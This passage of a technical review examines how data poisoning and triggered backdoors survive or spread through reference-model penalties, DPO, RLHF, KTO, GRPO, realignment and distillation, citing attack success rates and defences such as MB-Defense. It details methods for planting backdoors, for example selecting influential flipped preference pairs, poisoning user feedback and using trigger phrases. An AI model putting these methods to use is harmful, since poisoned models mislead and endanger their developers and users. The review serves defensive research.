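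Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by changing only the learning schedule. They found no strong run with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss, which fits the idea that training rarely reaches such solutions unaided.

Keeping a penalty on may not be enough either. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty on their 20 features. It disappeared when they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's during generation. The misalignment therefore depended on changes at that layer or earlier ones that the penalty didn't prevent. A KL penalty on outputs applies regardless of which internal activations change, but only on the training prompts, so misalignment could still return on other prompts.

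Early stopping is the obvious alternative, but studies disagree about how well it works. Betley and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct during training and found that harmful behavior began to spread beyond the coding task after about 40 steps, while the model was still improving at the task. They doubt that early stopping would be a simple remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that the spread came later, once the model had nearly learned the task, and that stopping in time eliminated it while keeping 93% of task performance on average. That result is useful to a customer who wants the model to learn the task, but if the task itself is the poison, the model still learns most of it.

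## Preference and reinforcement learning with a reference model

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer has to add a penalty to keep the model close to a reference model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which usually come after it, already include one in their standard objectives. Both learn from comparisons between responses, so an attacker can poison the data by marking the worse response as the better one. Developers also use preference training to repair poisoned models, but in these attacks the preference data itself is poisoned.

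### Where the reference model enters

RLHF starts with a set of prompts $x$, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives each response a score $R(x,y)$. Training fits the scores so that the probability of people preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The language model then generates its own responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to maximise

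$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards high-scoring responses, and the second charges the model for departing from the reference. The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference model gives the bad one with probability $r$. If a poisoned reward model scores the bad response $g$ points higher than the good one, the trained model gives it with probability $p$, where

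$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{r}{1-r}\,e^{g/\beta}$$

With $r=0.001$ and $g=1$, the bad response has a probability of 0.3% at $\beta=1$, 13% at $\beta=0.2$ and 96% at $\beta=0.1$. The value of $\beta$ determines how far a reward gap moves the model, but the model moves towards the bad response in every case.

DPO skips the reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the reward as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt, which leaves

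$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The developer can minimise this directly on the preference pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

### Why a flipped preference still works

Let $h$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. It measures how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the reference. The gradient for one pair is

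$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

At the start of training, $h$ is zero, so the weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is one half for every pair. The weight doesn't depend on how likely the preferred response is under the reference model, because the loss counts only changes since the reference. If an attacker has flipped the pair, the gradient makes the bad response more likely and the good one less likely.

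As with the token-by-token constraint, the weight shrinks during training but never changes sign, and a larger $\beta$ makes it shrink sooner. Once the odds of the bad response have risen a thousandfold, the weight is 67% of its starting value at $\beta=0.1$, 6% at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.2% at $\beta=1$. (The $\beta$ in front of the gradient matters less, because common optimisers rescale gradients.)

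The one-decision model shows what happens when flipped and honest pairs compete. In a group of prompts that look alike to the model, let every pair compare a good response with a bad one, and let a share $\rho$ of the pairs be flipped. The loss is lowest where

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{r}{1-r}\left(\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If a trigger marks all the flipped pairs, $\rho$ is 1 in their group and the right-hand side is infinite for any $\beta$, so the reference only delays the attack. Without a trigger, the attacker needs more than half the pairs in the group just to make the bad response more likely than it was in the reference. In supervised fine-tuning, a 10% share of bad examples would teach the model to give bad responses 10% of the time. With preference pairs, the honest pairs mark the bad response as worse, so if only 10% of pairs are flipped, the bad response becomes less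 likely than it was in the reference.

That protection depends on unpoisoned pairs that contain the bad behaviour. In a dataset about harmful requests, most pairs compare a more harmful answer with a less harmful one. Ordinary pairs about coffee would compare two answers that never mention the brand Norvale, so they would do little to counteract a few poisoned pairs that favour it.

### Triggered and untriggered poison in preference data

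In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested DPO on poisoned data with and without triggers. They trained three older models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, on 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness. In both attacks, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs. In the triggered attack, they also added a trigger to the prompts in those pairs.

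When the researchers chose the triggered pairs at random, the backdoor needed about 4% to 5% of the data, or roughly 1,700 to 2,100 pairs. They then trained a model on clean data and used it to find the pairs likely to influence training most. They report that 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, was enough when selected this way.

The table shows the strength of the backdoor after five passes through the data. A separate reward model, trained on clean preferences, rated the harmfulness of responses to 200 test prompts. Each value is the difference between its ratings with and without the trigger.

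| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

By this measure, the selected 0.5% had only about half the effect of the random 4% on Mistral and Gemma. The best support for the 0.5% figure comes from GPT-4's ratings of the Llama model on a scale from 1 to 5, which were 3.42 for the selected 0.5% and 3.43 for the random 4%. A selected 1% came close to or exceeded the random 4% on all three models. Selection also requires access to the model's internals, and the chosen pairs don't always transfer to other models. The most influential 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, while Llama's barely overlapped with either.

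Poisoning without a trigger was much harder. On Mistral, the only model in this test, poisoning a selected 25% of the data had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%, and poisoning randomly chosen pairs with a trigger worked better at far lower rates. A quarter of the dataset is more than 10,000 pairs, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical for a real attacker to poison.

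The one-decision model predicts a gap of this kind. It also predicts no net change from the reference when half the pairs are flipped. This is compatible with the effect at 50%, because the untriggered score compares the poisoned model with one trained on clean preferences, so an attack that only cancels the safety training counts as a success. Selected pairs have more influence than average, which may be why half as many were enough.

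Lowering $\beta$ strengthened the backdoor in Llama 2 7B at poisoning rates of both 4% and 5%, because the model could move further from the reference. This result does not establish a safe value of $\beta$. The other experiments all used $\beta=0.1$, and the backdoors took hold at that value.

RLHF was about as vulnerable as DPO when the poisoned examples with triggers were chosen at random. In earlier work on RLHF, however, selecting pairs by their reward gap did not help the attacker, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages of training make it harder to attack efficiently.

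*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and RLHF theoretically. It suggests that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference than RLHF does, and that this gap grows as the attacker's target gets further from the reference. In its analysis of RLHF with a KL term, the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs depends on $\beta$ and on the distance between the target and the reference. The comparison may not carry over to an ordinary DPO run, because the paper studies simplified models, assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the training setup, and uses a version of DPO with an extra penalty on changes to the weights.

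### Preference losses with and without a reference

If the reference model gave much protection, losses that omit it should be easier to poison. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of triggered attacks on preference data, allows this comparison. In one type of attack, the preferred responses mention a chosen brand, politician or political topic. In the other, preference pairs with their labels swapped make the model worse in one respect, such as helpfulness, whenever the trigger appears. The poisoned shares in the main experiments were 3% and 5%.

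For the second type, *PoisonBench* compares five losses on Llama-2-7B. Attack success in the table is how far a reward model's score falls when the trigger is present, averaged over attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness. It is not the share of responses where the attack succeeds. The stealth score is 100 minus the change in the reward model's score when the trigger is absent.

| Loss | Uses a reference model | Attack success | Stealth |
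|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | 29.96 | 93.50 |
| rDPO | yes | 28.59 | 95.09 |
| SLiC-HF | no | 28.43 | 95.36 |
| SimPO | no | 27.56 | 95.66 |
| IPO | yes | 22.69 | 88.39 |

The two losses without a reference model were slightly harder to poison than DPO. A gap of a point or two means little, because each loss has its own settings and the comparison covers only one model, but the results show no sign that using a reference model in the loss gave DPO an advantage. Even rDPO, which is designed to tolerate wrongly labelled pairs, did hardly better, probably because it is designed for random errors and the flipped pairs all had the same trigger.

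IPO was the most resistant, and its formula suggests why. For each pair, it minimises

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays a similar role to $\beta$. DPO always gains from raising $h$ further, but IPO has a fixed target and pulls the model back if it overshoots. In the one-decision model, a triggered attack on IPO stops at $h=1/(2\tau)$. With $\tau=0.1$, that multiplies the odds of the bad response by about 150, which would be harmless for a response that started at one in a million but not for one that started at one in a hundred. IPO also had the lowest stealth score, so its behaviour without the trigger changed most.

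The choice of model and trigger mattered far more than the loss. In the content attacks, which all used DPO, the average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Changing the trigger could also make a resistant model look vulnerable. The share of Llama-3-8B's responses that mentioned Tesla rose by about 6 percentage points with the standard trigger, a short everyday question, and by 97 points when the trigger was a word that did not fit the context.

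The stage of training also mattered. When Fu and colleagues poisoned the preference stage, the average increase was 3.6 points for Phi-2 and 42.5 for Llama-3-8B. When they poisoned the supervised stage instead, it was 86.4 and 95.3.

### Learning the preference without the response

DPO may be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning because it trains on the difference between two responses. A model can lower the loss by making the rejected response less likely, even if the preferred one does not become more likely. In a poisoned pair, the bad response is the preferred one. If the good response becomes a thousand times less likely and the bad one ten times less likely, $h$ rises as much as if the bad response had become a hundred times more likely and the good one had not changed. The lost probability goes to other responses, which the one-decision model leaves out.

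An experiment by Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, fits this explanation. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs favoured negative remarks about artificial intelligence, with the topic as the trigger. Before training, Pythia gave the negative response a higher probability than its alternative on 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen did so on 1.3%. After training, the figures were 98.7% and 99.6%.

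Yet when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts about AI, only 30% of Pythia's responses and 7% of Qwen's were negative, up from 1% for each. A developer who checks only which response a model rates higher could therefore greatly overestimate how often it will produce the bad one. In the main experiments by Wu and colleagues, which used supervised fine-tuning, attack success rates were 82% to 100% with poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. Those experiments used other tasks and mostly other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

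### Poison from ordinary user feedback

Some companies also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can write prompts and rate responses but cannot write the responses. The attacker words a question so that the model is about equally likely to give a normal answer or a false one the attacker has chosen, then upvotes the false one.

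Most of their experiments used KTO, a loss for single rated responses:

$$L_{\text{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\sigma\left(f\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z_0(x)\right]\right)\right]$$

The rating $f$ is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. The term $z_0(x)$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference on the prompt $x$, so the reference appears in the loss twice.

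They trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them poisoned, with $\beta=0.1$. The share of multiple-choice questions on which the model accepted a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. Test questions did not include the attacker's prompts, so this was poisoning without a planted trigger, confined to one subject. Adding clean feedback did little to weaken the effect, and with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the rate for false news was still 73%.

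In free-form answers, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a larger run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of its answers contained false content.

Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable to that under KTO, but by their numbers, the attack was much weaker under DPO. With the same dataset size and poisoning rate, DPO gave 11% on the multiple-choice questions about the animal and 5% in open-ended answers. The attack can work to some extent under both losses, but its strength depends on which one is used.

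The attacker's prompts also avoid most of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the false answer to a plain question only once in a thousand times. Raising that to 90% would mean a KL divergence of about 5.9. On a prompt where the false answer already has a probability of 50%, raising it to 90% means a divergence of only 0.37. The penalty is computed on the attacker's prompt, but the learned behavior then carries over to the plain question.

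### Reinforcement learning on shared responses

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a natural defence against strange text, because the model trains on its own responses. If it would insert a certain phrase once in a million responses, the reward almost never reinforces that phrase. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied a setting without this defence, where several participants train models together and share their responses, so an attacker can contribute text that the honest models would never write.

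The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Response $i$ has an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every token of a response more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The reward in these experiments checked only the format and the final answer. An attacker could therefore submit a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an irrelevant phrase at the start, and training would reinforce the phrase along with the solution.

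One of four participants was malicious and supplied a quarter of the responses, without using a trigger. With no KL term, the honest participants' 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 models inserted the phrase in nearly all their solutions within 40 training steps. Blagoev and colleagues repeated this attack with KL weights of 0.01 and 0.1. They found that the penalty gave minimal protection and harmed ordinary learning when there was no attack. They did not test it against their other attacks, which taught false arithmetic, untrusted code and needlessly long answers.

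A rough calculation shows why these weights were too small. Each group had twelve responses, three of them from the attacker. Early in training, the honest models mostly fail, so suppose only the attacker's three responses are correct. Their advantage is 1.73, and that of the other nine is −0.58. If inserting the phrase is a single decision with probability $p$, the rewards push its log-odds up with a strength of 0.43, however small $p$ is. The KL term pulls them down with a strength of

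$$\beta\,p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{r}{1-r}\right]$$

For a phrase with a reference probability of one in a million, the pull is at most 0.35 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.035 at $\beta=0.01$. The attacker's advantage shrinks as the honest models improve, but they may have learned the phrase by then. At $p=0.99$ and $\beta=0.1$, the pull is only about 0.02.

Rejecting improbable responses worked better than penalising change from the reference model. In one defence, each participant rejected an incoming response if any token was not among the 50 most likely at that point under its own model. This stopped the inserted phrase and the untrusted code. It did not stop the false arithmetic, because a wrong digit is often among the likely tokens, or the long answers, because the model itself generated them. The check also works only when all participants have the same model.

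These results are compatible with the finding that a lower $\beta$ strengthens backdoors under DPO. A larger $\beta$ can reduce how far an attack moves the model and still be too small to stop it, and models also learned backdoors under DPO at $\beta=0.1$. $\beta$ also works differently in the two methods. In DPO, it determines how quickly the gradient from each preference pair shrinks, while in GRPO it sets the weight of a penalty relative to the advantages.

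The attacks also differed in what opposed them during training. Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped preferences between existing responses, and most of the other pairs in their data favoured harmless answers. In the GRPO experiments, the attacker wrote new text, and the reward was the same with or without the phrase, so only the KL term directly opposed the attack. Many developers now omit the KL term, which avoids keeping a second model in memory, and Blagoev and colleagues cite several recent versions of GRPO without it.

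## Alignment training before and after poisoning, and poisoned reference models

A reference-matching loss acts during training on the poisoned data. Developers also rely on the model's earlier safety training and on realignment, which is further training on good examples afterwards. Both can leave a backdoor in place, and if a developer then uses the resulting model as a reference, the loss will train the next model to match a poisoned one.

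### Models that already have safety training

In 2023, Xu and colleagues poisoned the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Meta had further trained the chat version with RLHF. The attack success rate (ASR) was lower in the chat model on all three tasks: 76.3% versus 96.5% in the base model for film reviews, 45.6% versus 83.3% for hate speech, and 72.2% versus 84.4% for emotions in tweets.

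Xu and colleagues suggest that RLHF mitigates backdoors. However, the chat model had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two, and it covers only one pair of models. The gap between the models was widest for hate speech, the task closest to what safety training teaches. Adding correct worked examples to the prompt lowered the attack success rate further in both models, to 28.5% for hate speech in the chat model.

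The one-decision model gives little reason to expect strong protection from earlier safety training. A fully trained model gives the bad response with probability $\rho$ wherever it started, so earlier safety training can only delay the attack. The delay is also short. If every example in a group is poisoned and each step raises the log-odds of the bad response in proportion to $1-p$, raising $p$ from 0.1% to 90% takes less than twice as many steps as raising it from 50% to 90%.

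Later evidence is mixed. When Li and colleagues planted the long-passage backdoor, the safety-trained Llama-3B complied with only seven fewer of the 50 triggered requests than its base version, and the safety-trained Qwen-4B with only four fewer.

At the lower poisoning rate in the agent experiment, by contrast, the safety-trained version of each model issued the attacker's command more often than the base version did. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the user's request in that experiment was harmless, so the earlier training may have offered little protection.

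Safety training can also help an attacker avoid detection. Neither safety-trained model complied with any harmful request that lacked the passage, so a developer who tested only such requests would have found nothing wrong.

Differences between models may also come from pretraining. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, a rare-word trigger had an ASR of 83.5% in Llama2-7B and 48.6% in Qwen3-8B. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-8B was harder to change because its pretraining used about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. A trigger based on sentence structure still reached 87.6% in Qwen3-8B, so any protection from pretraining depends on the trigger.

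### Good examples after the poison

Realignment is usually more supervised fine-tuning, for example on harmful requests paired with refusals. If the poisoning had no trigger, these examples directly oppose it. A model that refuses only 20% of the time gives the opening of a refusal a probability of about 0.2, so training pushes that probability up with a strength of about 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

A backdoored model already refuses when the trigger is absent. If it gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.98, the training push toward refusal, which is one minus that probability, is only 0.02. With the trigger present, the probability might be 0.1 and the push 0.9, but no realignment example contains the trigger. Realignment examples can therefore weaken the backdoor only through weights that triggered and untriggered prompts share.

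Li and colleagues tested this by training five backdoored models on 50 refusals. Each cell gives the rate before realignment, then the rate after.

| Backdoored model | Passage absent (clean ASR) | Passage present (ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 56% → 6% |
| Qwen-4B | 0% → 0% | 64% → 72% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 82% → 88% |
| Llama-3B | 10% → 100% | 96% → 100% |
| Llama-1B | 78% → 70% | 84% → 86% |

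Realignment nearly removed the backdoor from Qwen-4B-Instruct. In the other four models ASR rose, but only by one to four requests out of 50, so it is safest to say it hardly changed. Li and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on both the model family and its earlier alignment. Earlier alignment alone doesn't determine the outcome, since the two safety-trained models ended with ASRs of 6% and 88%.

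The result for Llama-3B is strange, because training on refusals should not stop a model from refusing. Li and colleagues describe it as a collapse of the refusal mechanism. The model may instead have begun to produce useless text, which the scoring would also have counted as compliance. In either case, the developer would have made the model worse by trying to repair it.

Other studies also found that clean training had small effects. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* poisoned 20% of a 52,000-example dataset so that models would answer rudely when a trigger appeared, then trained the models further on 128 clean examples. In Llama2-7B, ASR fell from 83.5% to 80.3% when the trigger was a rare word, from 96.3% to 94.5% when it was a sentence structure, and from 96.3% to 91.3% when it was an inserted sentence.

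With the fourth trigger, the style in which GPT-4o rewrites an instruction, ASR fell from 83.5% to 1.8%, probably because this backdoor also fired on ordinary instructions. In the version of the attack that taught the model to refuse, the poisoned model handled only 16.5% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 57.8% for an unpoisoned model. Clean examples can correct a backdoor that misfires on similar inputs, because the model answers those inputs incorrectly.

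In *MirageBackdoor*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how further training affects a backdoor that changes the final answers to reasoning problems. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples lowered the average attack success rate from 95.8% to 94.0%, and adding reinforcement learning lowered it to 92.1%. The largest drop was on school mathematics problems, from 93.7% to 81.7%.

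In 2023, Xu and colleagues tried further training on a different clean classification task. Across twelve combinations of poisoned task and later task, the final ASR was between 73.9% and 100%. They report no significant decrease, although ASR fell by 20 points in one combination.

More clean training can have a larger effect. Souly and colleagues reduced the attack success rate in a Llama model to nearly zero by fine-tuning it on enough clean data after the poisoned data. Many small changes to shared weights may eventually disrupt a backdoor, even if no example directly trains the model against it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell when this has happened.

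### Planting and removing known triggers

Realignment would be far more effective if its examples contained the trigger, but the developer usually doesn't know what the trigger is. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* proposes a workaround called MB-Defense. The developer plants harmless backdoors, then trains the model to ignore their triggers, hoping it will also ignore the attacker's.

In the first stage, the developer adds four made-up triggers to the instruction data, each paired with a fixed string of random words. Each trigger appears in 1% of the examples. The model then learns the attacker's backdoor and the developer's four backdoors together.

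The second stage uses 128 clean examples that a person can check. Let $x$ be an instruction and $y$ its normal response. Let $x_d$ be the same instruction with one of the developer's triggers, and $y_d$ the random words tied to that trigger. The published loss for one such set is

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

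with $\lambda = 0.1$. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean example. The second rewards the model for making the normal response more likely than the random words when the trigger is present.

As printed, the second term would have almost no effect at the start. It pushes $\log R$ up with a strength of $\lambda R\,(1-\sigma(R))$, where $R$ is the ratio inside $\sigma$, and this strength is close to zero when $R$ is. If the random words were a million times as likely as the normal response, the strength would be about 0.00000005, compared with about 0.1 if $\log R$ were inside $\sigma$. With $\log R$ there, the second term would be the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model, and the researchers' program may use that version.

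The table gives the results for backdoors that made the models rude. Accuracy is the share of 218 ordinary instructions that the model followed correctly, as judged by GPT-4o. Each cell gives the poisoned model's score, then its score after MB-Defense.

| Attacker's trigger | ASR, Llama2-7B | Accuracy, Llama2-7B | ASR, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% → 0.9% | 54.6% → 54.6% | 48.6% → 0.5% | 84.9% → 81.2% |
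| Sentence structure | 96.3% → 0.0% | 56.9% → 53.2% | 87.6% → 0.0% | 83.5% → 78.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3% → 0.5% | 50.9% → 54.1% | 82.1% → 0.0% | 80.7% → 78.0% |
| Rewriting style | 83.5% → 0.0% | 42.2% → 51.4% | 60.6% → 0.0% | 78.0% → 76.6% |

For backdoors that made the models refuse ordinary requests, ASR after the defence was at most 3.7%. Accuracy fell more in the newer model. Unpoisoned Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 90.4%, and the defended models in the table were 9 to 14 points lower. The paper says the defence restores up to 98% of the unpoisoned model's accuracy, but that is the best of eight results for Qwen3-8B, and the other seven are between 85% and 90%.

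In the one-decision model, MB-Defense should fail, because each trigger forms its own group and training on one group doesn't affect another. Its success suggests that the network partly treats different triggers alike. The researchers tested this in Llama2-7B after the first stage by measuring how each trigger changed the final-layer activations. They found the two main directions of change for the attacker's triggers and for the developer's. On average, one set's directions accounted for 25% of the change caused by the other set's triggers for the rude backdoors, and 37% for the refusal backdoors. Random directions accounted for 0.1% or less.

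In Qwen3-8B, the developer's triggers also sometimes produced the attacker's refusals, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the developer's random words.

A KL penalty on clean prompts lacks this connection to the trigger, so it can leave a backdoor at full strength. MB-Defense gives the model inputs on which it misbehaves, though not the attacker's own. It needs no trusted reference model, but the developer must plant extra triggers during instruction tuning. It also offers little protection against trigger-free poisoning, which has no trigger to merge with the planted ones.

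How well MB-Defense works depends heavily on the number of planted triggers. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers kept ASR at or below 0.5% for all four attacks, but six gave ASRs of 39% to 97%. With one, the defence stopped three attacks but left the sentence-structure attack at 99.1%. The researchers suspect that too many triggers teach the model that anything odd in a prompt calls for an odd response. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger couldn't measure ASR to find the right number.

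The attacks were also easier to study than many real ones would be, because they involved 20% poisoned data and a single attacker. The researchers leave attacks with several triggers to future work.

### When the reference is poisoned

A matching loss trains the model to imitate the reference model. If the reference has a backdoor, the loss helps preserve it on any triggered prompt in the training data. Suppose a developer knows the trigger and adds triggered prompts with only good responses, so that $\rho = 0$, but the reference gives the bad response with probability $r = 0.9$. With the reference first in the KL divergence, the fully trained model gives the bad response with probability $\lambda r/(1+\lambda)$, which is 8% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 45% at $\lambda = 1$ and 82% at $\lambda = 10$. A stronger penalty therefore preserves more of the backdoor, although it would protect better if the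 reference were clean.

If the training data contain no triggered prompts, the penalty does not act on the backdoor. Ordinary training would probably have left the backdoor in place anyway, so a poisoned reference does little additional harm.

Unlike triggered poison, trigger-free poison makes the reference model show the slant or unsafe behaviour on ordinary prompts. The penalty for departing from the reference then discourages the model from unlearning that behaviour throughout training, and any good examples a developer adds have to outweigh the penalty.

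Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, provides the clearest tests of these predictions. When the student is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities, the reference-matching loss is the only objective. In the one-decision model, the student ends at $p = r$ in every group that has any prompts, so the share of triggered prompts affects only how fast it gets there.

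### Backdoors passed on by distillation

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, first tested distillation on ordinary instructions. They used six backdoored versions of Llama 2 as teachers and a clean Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters as the student. The teachers' attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 10.3% to 93.3%, while no student exceeded 5.7%. Five of the teachers had an ASR below 37%, so their students had less backdoor behavior to learn. The sixth teacher provides stronger evidence that little of the backdoor transfers, because its ASR was 93.3% and its student's was only 2.0%.

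The trigger words were rare or absent in the distillation prompts, so the teacher's probabilities carried almost no information about the backdoor. De Muri and colleagues then tested backdoors whose trigger words were individually common in those prompts. Students reached ASRs of up to about 60%, despite seeing few or no complete triggers. When the researchers varied the share of prompts containing at least one of the words, ASR rose with that share. Part of a trigger apparently shifts the teacher's probabilities enough for the student to learn the backdoor.

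Some of these transfers look less like backdoors when compared with the rates without the trigger. A Qwen2.5 student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so it had mostly lost its refusals in general. A Mistral student complied with about 21% in both cases. The trigger made a much larger difference when the teacher's hidden behaviour was to answer in French. Students then answered in French on 50% to 69% of triggered prompts and at most 3.3% of the others.

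In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (November 2026) put complete triggers in a small share of the prompts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses, and the loss compares its probabilities with the teacher's at every token, using KL(student ‖ teacher). The prompts come with no harmful responses for the student to copy.

With triggers in 0.5% of the prompts, the students' attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 32% to 72% across four pairs of models. At 2%, the ASR reached 89.2% when teacher and student were both versions of Llama-3.2-3B. That student also complied with 15.8% of harmful requests without the trigger, though this figure varied a lot between runs.

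The backdoor still spread when the researchers discarded every student response that contained harmful content. The loss can transmit the backdoor even when the student refuses, because the backdoored teacher still gives a compliant opening a high probability at the first token.

Fu and colleagues also averaged the teacher's log-probabilities across each pair of prompts that differed only in the trigger, and used the average for both prompts. The gap between the student's ASR with and without the trigger then fell to nearly zero. This is strong evidence that the student learns the backdoor from the difference between the teacher's responses to the two prompts.

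Older distillation methods passed on the same backdoor less strongly. Students that learned from the teacher's written responses, with or without its probabilities, still had ASRs of 53% to 62% at the same 2% share. Training only on a poisoned model's text, without a matching loss, is therefore not a reliable protection.

The researchers' own defence compares the teacher's probabilities for a prompt with those for a paraphrase that replaces its rare words. Where they differ by more than a set amount, the student learns from the paraphrase's probabilities. The defence cut ASR from 89.2% to 15.0%, and clean ASR fell to 5.0%. Clean fine-tuning after distillation left ASR at 55.0% and doubled clean ASR to 31.7%, perhaps because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The defence would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a topic, because a paraphrase keeps the subject of the question.

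Trigger-free poison needs no special prompts to spread from a teacher model to a student distilled from it. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) added 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25%, to a teacher's instruction data to slant its responses on one task, for instance by adding an advertisement to summaries of product reviews. The teacher gave biased responses 69.4% of the time, and the student 76.9%.

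When the attackers aimed for bias on all tasks, the student showed it about 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher on tasks that distillation had not covered. A ratio that large may reflect a very low rate in the teacher, but checking the teacher's behaviour would still not have been enough to predict the student's.

### Poison that enters before fine-tuning

Poisoned pretraining text can produce a poisoned reference model even if every later dataset is clean. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models on text that was 0.1% poisoned and followed the backdoor through three clean training stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe responses, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur naturally in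 a user's request.

The study's headline result for the 4-billion-parameter agent is that roughly 92% of prompts produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 sampled responses. The command appeared in 50.9% of individual responses, averaged over three training runs that ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%. This second figure is the ordinary ASR and the one to compare with other studies.

The success rate over 32 attempts is useful because an agent may meet the trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success. But it can make a weak backdoor look much stronger, so the rate per response is useful too. With a rare string as the trigger, the same method gave 10.5% over 32 attempts and only 1.8% per response. The clean rate was at most 0.06% per response, so it should be compared with the per-response rate of 50.9%, not the 92% over 32 attempts.

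| Stage | At least one of 32 responses | Single responses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% |

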